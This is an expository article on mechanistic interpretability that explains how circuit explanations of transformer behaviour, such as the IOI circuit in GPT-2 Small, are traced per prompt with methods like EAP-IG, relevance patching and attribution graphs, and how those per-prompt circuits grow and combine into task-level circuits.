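# How circuit explanations grow from one prompt to a whole dataset

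## What a circuit is, and why its size depends on the prompts it must cover

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's outputs by the internal parts that compute them. They usually explain a behaviour with a circuit, which consists of the parts of the network, and the connections between them, that are thought to produce it. They have traced circuits for small, well-defined tasks, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence or making a verb agree with its subject. Each of these circuits comes from a particular set of prompts, the texts that a model receives and continues. A circuit that explains the model's output on one prompt may not explain its output on another, so a circuit that covers a whole dataset may need many more parts than any single prompt in it uses.

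### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most circuit research follows the description of these layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the numbers for that token. Each layer computes something from the sum and adds the result back in. Layers communicate only through this sum, so the output of any part can affect any later part, even many layers later.

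Two kinds of components add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed, weighted mix of their residual streams to the stream at that position. The head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the residual stream and adds a fixed pattern back in proportion to that number. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's prediction.

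A component is whatever part of the model a researcher decides to count. It can be a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, an edge, or a learned feature. An edge is the connection that carries one part's output into another part's input. A learned feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that a second network has learned to pick out because it tends to represent one thing, such as a name that has already occurred in the sentence.

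The choice of unit greatly changes the count. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 model in which much of this research began, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, giving 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, and 32,491 edges in the usual way of drawing the graph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five somewhat larger models that have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. "A circuit of fifty components" is therefore a meaningful size only if we know what kind of component was counted.

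### The example task, and how to test a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bottle to", a competent model continues with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

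To find out which parts do this, researchers ablate components. Ablating a head means overwriting its activation while the model runs, for example with its average over many sentences. If the logit difference then falls from 3.5 to 2, the task depended on that head. The replacement value can also be zero, or the activation from another input, such as the corrupted sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bottle to", for which the right answer is "John". The choice of value matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a zero removes everything in the activation, including what is the same in every sentence (that the next word should be a name), while an average removes only what varies between sentences (which name it should be). The two ablations therefore test for different tasks, which may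 have different circuits.

Ablating components one at a time requires a separate model run for each, so large studies estimate the effect instead. An attribution score usually multiplies the change in a component's activation between the original and the corrupted sentence by the sensitivity of the logit difference to that activation. If a head has a score of 0.8, replacing its original activation with the corrupted one should lower the logit difference by roughly 0.8.

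Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the test runs the other way round. Ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour is left:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated}}{\text{logit difference of the whole model}}$$

If the whole model gives "Mary" a lead of 4 over "John" and the circuit alone gives it a lead of 3, the circuit is 75% faithful. The ideal score is 100%. A higher score is also a failure, because the circuit then does something the model does not.

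Researchers choose how high the faithfulness score must be, and circuit size depends heavily on that choice. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports results on 200 IOI prompts for an ordinarily trained model with GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The model needed 512 edges to reach 70% faithfulness, 1,000 for 85%, 4,000 for 90%, and 16,000, about half of all its edges, for 95%. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) use a threshold of 80% and describe circuits at that threshold as often containing less than 5% of a model's edges, which is consistent with these figures.

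### The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found for IOI in GPT-2 Small. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logits of the two names, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. At each step they replaced a head's activation, along one path at a time, with its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the drop in logit difference.

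The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and pass on the information that the name has occurred before. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to lower the attention that the three name mover heads give to "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Another eight heads are backup name mover heads, which do not normally move the name to the output but take over if the regular name movers are ablated, so ablating all the regular ones lowered the logit difference by only 5%. The remaining classes either supply the same duplicate signal by another route or, surprisingly, make the right answer less likely.

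Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they kept the 26 heads, each at the token positions where the circuit uses it, and replaced every other head activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to about 3.10, or 87% of the original, the figure often quoted. They then tested minimality, or whether every head is needed, and found that each contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference under some ablation.

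The third test, completeness, checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. If the model has a second mechanism that the circuit leaves out, the model can still do the task after some removals that stop the circuit from doing it. The two stayed alike when heads were removed at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a difference of up to 3.09 between them, nearly the whole effect. The circuit therefore fails its hardest test, as its discoverers acknowledge. It also covers only the heads. Its discoverers left the MLP blocks running in these tests, and when they removed every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

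All of these scores are averages over many prompts. The 87% is the circuit's mean logit difference divided by the model's mean logit difference. Suppose there are just two prompts. The model scores 4 on the first and 1 on the second, while the circuit scores 2 on both. The ratio of the means is 80%, but the circuit describes the model poorly on both prompts, since it gets 50% of the model's score on the first and 200% on the second.

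Something like this happens with the IOI circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored it prompt by prompt, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single prompts. Part of this variation may be an artefact of dividing by the model's own logit difference, which inflates the score when that difference is close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extremely poor scores tend to come from prompts on which the model's behaviour is weak, and regard them as largely benign. This explains the outliers, but it is less clear that it explains another of Miller and colleagues' findings, that the circuit does systematically better on sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary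 ... John") than on sentences that name the subject second.

Averaging affects the search for a circuit as well as the test. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2 points on one prompt in twenty and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.1, less than 3% of 3.56. A researcher who ranks heads by average effect may well leave it out, even though the model needs it on those prompts.

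The average holds only for the prompts that went into it. *Interpretability in the Wild* already included sentences with an extra mention of "Mary", so that both names occur twice and looking for the duplicate no longer identifies the right answer. GPT-2 Small got worse at these, giving the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) then ran the 26-head circuit by itself on similar prompts. On the original kind of sentence its faithfulness was 0.895, close to the 2022 figure. On the new ones the full model's logit difference dropped while the circuit's stayed high, which put faithfulness far above 1 and made the circuit a poor account of the model on these prompts. If the circuit carried out the three-step procedure exactly as described, it should have been unable to solve them at all.

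### Five components or eleven

The alternative to averaging is to trace a separate circuit for every prompt and then combine them. In an invented example with three prompts of the same task, each prompt's circuit has five components, and two of these, A and B, appear in all three circuits.

| Prompt | Components in its circuit | New components | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 5 |
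| 2 | A, B, F, G, H | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | A, B, I, J, K | 3 | 11 |

The circuit for this task has five components for any single prompt, but eleven for the whole dataset if it must include every component used on at least one prompt. Only two components are used on all three prompts, and nothing here suggests that those two could do the task alone.

If every prompt adds three components that no earlier prompt used, the total after 1,000 prompts is 2 + 3 × 1,000 = 3,002. But the extra components may all come from a pool of thirty, and the first three prompts may just have happened to use different ones. The total then can't exceed 32, however many prompts we trace. The table fits both possibilities, so we would need to trace more prompts to tell them apart.

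How far a circuit can grow depends on the units used to count it. GPT-2 Small has only 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit counted in those units must eventually level off and could never reach 3,002. A circuit that included all 156 would be the whole model and would explain nothing. Counting neurons leaves far more room for growth.

Measurements on real models suggest that both outcomes can occur. Li and Subramani traced 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks. They defined each prompt's circuit as the components with the highest attribution scores, with cut-offs ranging from the top 1% to the top 30%. They then measured how much of a typical circuit consists of components that appear in at least half of the circuits for that task. At the top 10% cut-off, the median was 88.6% when the components were heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. At the neuron level,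 almost all of a typical prompt's circuit was therefore absent from most of the other circuits for the same task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small that averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges per prompt. These circuits fell into distinct clusters, mainly according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they depended more on details of wording.

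### Why the thousandth prompt matters

If the total number of components stops growing, a finite account of the behaviour is possible. Researchers could trace prompts until new ones add almost nothing, study the components on the list, and have some reason to expect that the next prompt will use components already on it. The list might be long, but it would describe how the model does the task.

If the total keeps growing, each traced prompt explains mainly itself. A researcher could publish a correct circuit for a hundred sentences and still have little to say about the hundred-and-first. The same goes for any attempt to change a model's behaviour by acting on its circuit, because an edit to the components behind the sentences one has studied may leave untouched the components that other sentences use. (Whether endless growth would also mean that the model has no general procedure for the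 task, only a heap of rules of thumb, is a separate dispute.)

Wu and colleagues argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task is infeasible, because different templates for the same task activated different circuits in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and there are endless ways to phrase a task. Their finding that circuits differ between templates seems well supported, but their conclusion also requires that new templates keep activating new circuits, which an unlimited supply of templates does not guarantee. In their own results for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fall into two groups, with a good deal of overlap within each group and almost none between them. Even ten thousand more templates might all fit into these two groups, though some might activate new circuits.

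## Tracing a circuit for each prompt

To trace a circuit for one prompt, a researcher has to decide which components to count, which output to explain, what to compare the prompt with, how to score the components, and when to stop adding them. The remaining steps are mechanical. The researcher scores every component on that prompt, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and checks that they still produce the model's answer when everything else is ablated. Some of the five decisions change the size of the circuit by a factor of ten or more, so a comparison between prompts means little unless all five stay fixed.

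### What to count, what to explain, and what to compare it with

Attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them are parts of the model itself, and there are few enough of them to score in seconds. But they are coarse, so an MLP block that may help recall a capital on one prompt and finish a date on another counts as the same component both times. Neurons are much finer, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers trained a second network to find features instead. This network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. The approximation is never exact, so part of the computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret.

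Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons at the wrong point in the MLP block. The block first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into the numbers it adds to the residual stream. The earlier comparisons used the mixed numbers. Using the activations instead made circuits for the same behaviour about 100 times smaller, and a better scoring method (RelP, explained below) made them about as small as SAE circuits. This makes neurons attractive for measuring a union. They also need no extra training, leave no error term, and form a fixed list that doesn't depend on an autoencoder's training.

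Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. This is sensible for a single prompt, since a neuron may have one function at "Dallas" and another at the last token. Across prompts of different lengths, however, it would inflate the union of their circuits, because a neuron that had the same function one token later would count as new. Anyone who combines prompts has to match positions by their role in the sentence or ignore position.

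When a task has a known wrong answer, the natural choice of output to explain is the logit difference. It cancels whatever raises both answers equally, such as components that only predict that some name comes next. Most prompts have no obvious wrong answer, so for these Arora and colleagues explain the sum of the five highest logits. That works for any text, but the sum doesn't depend on which of the five is highest. If "Austin" and "Texas" are both among them, a neuron that raises one by 1 point and lowers the other by 1 point scores zero, even though it may determine the answer.

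The comparison prompt determines what counts as part of the behaviour. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) corrupt an IOI sentence by replacing the repeated name with a third one. For multiple-choice questions, they keep the options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuit should contain whatever connects the question to the options. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for circuit methods, changes the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez point out that this mostly picks out edges that match labels. The same multiple-choice question would therefore get two quite different circuits, each valid for its own comparison prompt.

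A researcher can also compare each activation with zero instead of using a second prompt. This suits ordinary text, which has no ready-made corrupted version, but it gives credit to components that are active on every input. For this reason, Arora and colleagues manually removed from their circuits 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. If they had kept these neurons, the core of every task would probably have included them.

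### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Ablating edges one at a time takes two model runs per edge. ACDC, which automates this, needed about five hours for one IOI sentence in GPT-2 Large when Wu and Barez timed it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) took less than ten seconds, because it computes an ordinary attribution score for every edge at once:

$$a_e = (e - e') \cdot \nabla_e L$$

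Here $e$ is the edge's value on the original prompt, $e'$ is its value on the corrupted prompt, $L$ is the output to explain, and the gradient $\nabla_e L$ measures how sensitive $L$ is to small changes in $e$.

EAP can misjudge an edge because it measures this sensitivity only at the original prompt. Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the original. As the number rises from 0 to 1, the logit difference increases by 3 during the first half and then stays flat. The slope at the original prompt is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0, although removing the edge would lower the logit difference by 3.

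EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, adds integrated gradients to fix this. It converts both prompts into the lists of numbers that the model starts from, $z$ and $z'$, and makes a series of $m$ blends that run from mostly corrupted to fully original. It runs the model on each blend, takes the gradient each time, and averages:

$$a_e = (e - e') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

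In the example, the slope is 6 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 3 and the edge gets about the right score. Wu and Barez use 20 blends. Arora and colleagues explain that the method is still approximate because it multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. If the activation changes quickly at one stage of the path and slowly at another, the stages get the wrong weights.

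A more serious problem for prompt-by-prompt work is that the scores are noisy and rate each edge alone, even though the effects of two edges may not add up. Averaging over a dataset hides some of this, since an edge that scores high by accident on a few prompts ends up with a lower average, which can't happen with a single prompt. With 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's edges, Wu and Barez's per-prompt IOI circuits recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a task circuit of the same size recovered roughly 65% on the dataset. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the total, to beat a random selection. Using up to 1,000 blends instead of 20 did not help.

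### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) gets by with one gradient calculation instead of a series. It runs the model normally on the prompt, but for the gradient calculation it pretends that most of the model is linear. It holds three things constant at the values they took on that prompt: the attention weights of every head, the factor by which each layer rescales its input, and the curved part of each neuron's response. The score has the same form as before, now with a gradient from the simplified model:

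$$\text{RelP}_v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is the component's activation on the original prompt and $v(x')$ its activation on the corrupted one, or zero if there is none.

For a linear function, slope times value gives the exact contribution, so averaging over a path is unnecessary. One part of a Llama model remains nonlinear even after the freezing, because a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream. If the readings are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but slope times value assigns 6 to each reading, for a total of 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient when it passes through such a product. With this correction, the scores keep the same total from layer to layer, so a statement like "this neuron accounts for 0.5% of the output" has a definite meaning.

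Freezing the attention weights means that a component gets no credit if it works only by changing where a head attends, as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit do. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with heads and MLP blocks as components, and its best variant matched the best other methods on IOI. Averaged over the benchmark's five tasks, it only tied with plain EAP, so its advantage may be largely limited to finer components.

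### About 200 neurons for a task, 257 for a prompt

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger Meta model. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four types of sentence, with 300 pairs of original and corrupted sentences for finding each circuit and 40 held-out pairs for testing it. They averaged each neuron's score over the 300 pairs, kept the neurons with the highest averages, and set all the others to their mean activations. Their faithfulness score subtracts what the model can do with every node ablated:

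$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{all ablated}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{all ablated}}}$$

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and that ablating only those neurons removed almost all of the behaviour. But it took about 100,000 edges between neurons to pass 80% faithfulness.

They then studied single prompts, using the chat version of the same model and 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For each question, they kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. The Dallas question gave 257 neurons. They picked by hand 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Rescaling the activations in any group except the one for "state" changed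 the model's top answer. This is good evidence that the groups matter, but it doesn't show how much of the answer the 257 neurons would preserve on their own, let alone the 23.

The agreement circuit is a task circuit and the Dallas circuit is a per-prompt circuit, so the two numbers don't show that one question about Dallas requires a larger circuit than a whole grammatical task. They come from different versions of the model, different outputs and different stopping rules. The task circuit may also be missing neurons that only a few agreement sentences need, because averaging can exclude them.

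The size of the union over all 50 questions would be more useful, but Arora and colleagues don't give it. In a follow-up, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the whole set again with the same threshold and automatically group neurons that respond to similar words and promote similar answers. They report 64 groups, but they set that number themselves, so we can't use it to work out whether the 257 neurons grow to 300 or to 3,000. For another dataset, about 150 rewordings of one request for medical advice, they list the sizes of five of the 20 groups. These five contain 148 neurons in total, so the union has at least that many, but we can't tell how it grows as prompts are added.

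Other experiments in the 2026 neuron paper do show why a union must be larger than a typical circuit. Across 10,000 addition problems, one neuron had an average score of 2.40% when the sum ended in 1 and 0.04% when it did not. With a threshold of 0.5%, this neuron would usually be in the circuit for 20 + 1 but not in the one for 20 + 2. Arora and colleagues found neurons tied to each of the ten final digits. On 54 prompts that asked for the opposite of a word in nine languages, they found hundreds of neurons strongly tied to a particular language, including one with an average score of 24% on the Hindi prompts and zero on the others. Adding more sums to a dataset should soon stop yielding new digit neurons, because there are only ten final digits. Adding more languages could yield new language neurons for much longer.

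### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a method for tracing single prompts through learned features. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network whose features stand in for the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one, so one feature can replace a chain of components that pass the same information along. They train the transcoder to reproduce the MLP outputs with only a few features active at a time.

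For a particular prompt, they replace the MLP blocks with these features and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values that the original model computed. They also add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the patched model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Because everything between the features is now linear, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions from the nodes before it, apart from a constant. The contribution of node $s$ to node $t$ is

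$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the paths from $s$ to $t$ that don't pass through another feature. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens.

The full graph is far too large to read, so they prune it. They drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $\hat A$, each entry is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another. Influence also travels through intermediate nodes, so they add up paths of every length:

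$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

They rank the nodes by their total influence on the predicted tokens and keep the top ones that together account for a set share of that influence, 80% by default. Then they prune the edges in a similar way. A person still has to interpret what remains by grouping features with similar roles, then changing the groups' activations to test them.

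This often fails. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and they say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That may be good enough for a single case study, but it is a problem for a union, because a researcher who keeps only the readable graphs is no longer sampling the dataset, and the discarded prompts may well be the ones with the most unusual components. The count also misses any influence that runs through error terms, because that influence belongs to no feature.

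### Query Circuits

Wu and Barez build circuits from the heads, MLP blocks and edges of the original model. To deal with noisy scores, they build several candidate circuits for a prompt and choose the best, a method they call best-of-N sampling. They take a question and nine paraphrases of it, and score all edges with EAP-IG separately on each of the ten versions. They build one circuit from each set of scores, all with the same number of edges. They run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one that comes closest to the full model. They had GPT-4o write the paraphrases for exam questions, reordered the numbers for arithmetic, and used nine other IOI sentences for IOI.

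To choose between candidates they needed a score that behaves well on single prompts. Ordinary faithfulness often rose above 100% or fell below zero on exam questions, and jumped around as they added edges. They replaced it with normalised deviation faithfulness:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\!\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

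If the model scores 4 on the original question and 0 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 3 or 5 gets 75%, and a circuit that scores 8 or more gets 0%.

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, circuits of 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model's 386,713) reached an average NDF of about 60% in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges, over half the total, to match that. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits of 5,000 edges (0.3% of the total) reached about 40% on astronomy questions, while EAP-IG alone did not reach that level with 300,000. Randomly constructed circuits scored around 10 to 20% on such questions, so the 60% is less impressive than it would be if random circuits scored zero.

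The best of ten circuits may look good however the ten were made, especially since the same prompt is used to choose it and to test it. Wu and Barez partly address this by also choosing the best of ten random circuits, which stayed near 20% on astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Selection alone therefore can't explain the result, but it may explain part of it, because adding random noise to the scores instead of paraphrasing the question also produced some small, faithful circuits, though not as good ones.

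For one IOI sentence, Wu and Barez compared the task circuit with six circuits found from the sentence and five of its paraphrases, all with 500 edges. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. They reasonably take these as evidence of a shared mechanism. But with so little overlap, two prompts could also end up with different circuits just because the search settled on different candidates. The method is also slow. On astronomy questions, it took an average of 132 seconds to find and test one circuit, compared with 9.5 seconds for EAP-IG with 20 blends. At those rates, a growth curve that needs one circuit for each of 1,000 prompts would take about 37 hours instead of less than three.

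### When to stop adding components

The simplest stopping rule is to keep a fixed share of components, as Li and Subramani did with cut-offs from 1% to 30%. In their models, the top 1% is about 2,300 to 3,500 neurons, whether the prompt is easy or hard. Wu and Barez's fixed edge budgets work the same way. This makes tracing methods easy to compare, since every method gets the same number of components. But the rule sets the size of every circuit in advance, so it can't show that one prompt needs more components than another.

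Arora and colleagues' fixed threshold lets the circuit's size vary, and it takes little compute because it requires no further model runs once the scores are computed. However, it counts the components that individually have a large effect, which is not the same as the number needed for the prompt.

The alternative is to fix the faithfulness and add components in order of score until the circuit reaches, say, 80% on that prompt. A hypothetical model with 1,000 components whose effects add up shows how much the rules can differ. On prompt X, ten components contribute 8% of the answer each. On prompt Y, 200 components contribute 0.4% each. In both cases, the remaining components share the last 20% equally.

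| Stopping rule | Circuit for X | Circuit for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of components | 50 | 50 |
| Score of at least 0.5% | 10 | 0 |
| 80% faithfulness | 10 | 200 |

With the fixed share, the circuit for X contains 40 components that barely matter, chosen almost arbitrarily from 990, while the circuit for Y explains only 20% of the answer. The threshold selects exactly the right components for X but none for Y, where the computation is spread across the most components. Only the faithfulness rule shows that Y needs twenty times as many components as X.

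Fixed faithfulness per prompt is therefore the best of the three stopping rules for measuring a union, though neither Arora and colleagues nor Wu and Barez use it. Anthropic's pruning is similar, but its 80% refers to influence within the graph, not to what the model can still do after ablation. The rule requires several test runs per prompt, and prompts on which the model barely prefers the right answer have to be set aside because their scores are unstable. Faithfulness can also rise past 80% and fall back as the circuit grows, so the rule should require it to stay near the target over the next few circuit sizes, preferably using a score like NDF that penalises overshooting.

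The size of a traced circuit also depends on the search method. For the same exam questions and the same 60% target, EAP-IG gave circuits of about 200,000 edges and best-of-N sampling gave circuits of 5,000. A traced circuit's size is therefore an upper limit on the number of edges needed for a prompt, and a better method may find a smaller circuit.

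## Combining per-prompt circuits into one account of the task

Tracing a thousand prompts produces a thousand lists of components. To describe the task as a whole, a researcher has to combine these into one list. There are at least five ways to do this, and they can give different results on the same prompts because each answers a different question.

### Five circuits from the same five prompts

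This example uses an invented model with five components, whose effects add up, and a dataset of five prompts. Each number below is the percentage of the model's answer that a component contributes on a prompt. Bold numbers mark the components in each prompt's circuit, which is built by adding components from largest contribution to smallest until it reaches 80% faithfulness.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
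|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1, 2 and 3 (each) | **50** | **30** | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 4 | **50** | 0 | **30** | 0 | 20 |
| Prompt 5 | **30** | 0 | 0 | **60** | 10 |
| Circuits that contain it | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 46 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Let $C_i$ be the circuit for prompt $i$ and $n$ the number of prompts. The usage frequency of a component $c$ is the share of prompts whose circuit contains it:

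$$f(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c \in C_i]$$

The union $U$, the core $I$ and the consensus set $S_P$ depend only on these frequencies:

$$U = \{c : f(c) > 0\}, \qquad I = \{c : f(c) = 1\}, \qquad S_P = \{c : f(c) \ge P\}$$

The union, here A, B, C and D, contains every component that appears in at least one prompt's circuit. The core, here only A, contains the components that appear in every prompt's circuit. The consensus set at P = 50%, here A and B, contains those that appear in at least half of the circuits. Lowering P from 100% towards zero gradually expands the core into the union.

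The other two ways don't need per-prompt circuits. One is to average each component's attribution score $a_i(c)$ over the dataset and keep the $k$ components with the highest averages. This finds the components that matter most to the average result. With $k = 3$ it gives A, B and C.

The other is to search for one set $M$ of at most $k$ components that comes as close as possible to the full model across the dataset:

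$$M_k = \arg\min_{|M| \le k} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(\text{model}(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt and $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. This shows how well a single fixed circuit of a given size can do the task. If $D$ is the square of the shortfall from 100%, the best set of three is A, C and D.

| Way of combining | Task circuit | Faithfulness on prompts 1–3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
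|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | A, B, C, D | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Core | A | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Consensus set, P = 50% | A, B | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Top three by average score | A, B, C | 100% | 80% | 30% |
| Optimised set of three | A, C, D | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Only the union reaches 80% on every prompt. In a real model, effects don't simply add up, so a union needs the same ablation test as any other circuit. A union can also be larger than the dataset requires. If 70% faithfulness were enough, A, C and D would be sufficient for all five prompts, but the union of the per-prompt circuits would still contain B, because B scores higher than C on the first three prompts.

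A single tracing error can remove a component from the core. If the tracing method overlooks a component on 1% of prompts, independently each time, the chance that it stays in the core of 1,000 prompts is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. A consensus with a 90% threshold would almost certainly keep it.

Researchers also use "core" more loosely. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features behind linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept such as toxicity from a model's activations. Across 100 prompts, the features that best predicted a probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, and the paper describes them as a shared core beneath circuits that otherwise differ. This is good evidence that the circuits share some features. But if a random feature appears in 1% of the circuits, these would appear in only 6% to 21%, too few to qualify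 for a 50% consensus set or a core in the strict sense.

### How averaging loses a decisive component

Most published task circuits come from averaging. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A researcher scores every edge on every prompt, averages each edge's scores across prompts, and takes the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness on held-out prompts, generally at least 80%.

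In the example, this procedure stops at A, B and C, which pass because their mean faithfulness is 82%. It leaves out D, which contributes 60% of the answer on prompt 5, and the circuit explains only 30% on that prompt. D's average contribution is 12%, which ranks it behind B and C, although neither of them contributes more than 30% on any prompt. The optimised set never drops below 70% on any prompt, but it would fail the same test because its mean is 76%.

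Adding more prompts in the same mix wouldn't bring D back, because its average would stay the same. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel out. A component that raises the right answer by 30 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 30 on the rest has an average of zero. Averaging absolute values would prevent this, but would still leave out components that matter only rarely.

Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that the model uses on few examples. They also show that one faithful circuit can merge the mechanisms of two different tasks, so a circuit's faithfulness doesn't show that the model handles all the prompts the same way.

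### Optimising one circuit for the whole dataset

There are far too many possible sets of edges to try them all. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, makes the search manageable by letting an edge be partly present. Each edge gets a number $z$ between 0 and 1, called its mask, and carries a blend of its values on the original and the corrupted prompt:

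$$z \cdot (\text{original value}) + (1 - z) \cdot (\text{corrupted value})$$

The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, and the same masks apply to every prompt. It minimises the average KL divergence between the model's outputs and the circuit's, which is zero when the two assign the same probability to every token and grows as they differ. A second term in the loss pushes the number of edges down towards a target. After training, the edges whose masks exceed a threshold such as 0.5 form the circuit.

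Because the masks change together, the method can take account of edges that replace or depend on each other, which attribution scores can't do. Bhaskar and colleagues compared it with EAP and ACDC on IOI sentences from 30 templates in GPT-2 Small, with all circuits limited to about 3.4% of the edges. With 200 prompts, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25, ACDC 0.92 and EAP 3.47. For comparison, they put the divergence from choosing at random between the two names at 0.69. With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning improved slightly to 0.20, while EAP got slightly worse, at 3.78. Averaging 500 times as many scores therefore didn't help EAP, which suggests that its trouble here was the scoring itself and not a shortage of prompts. (This was plain EAP. EAP-IG may well do better.)

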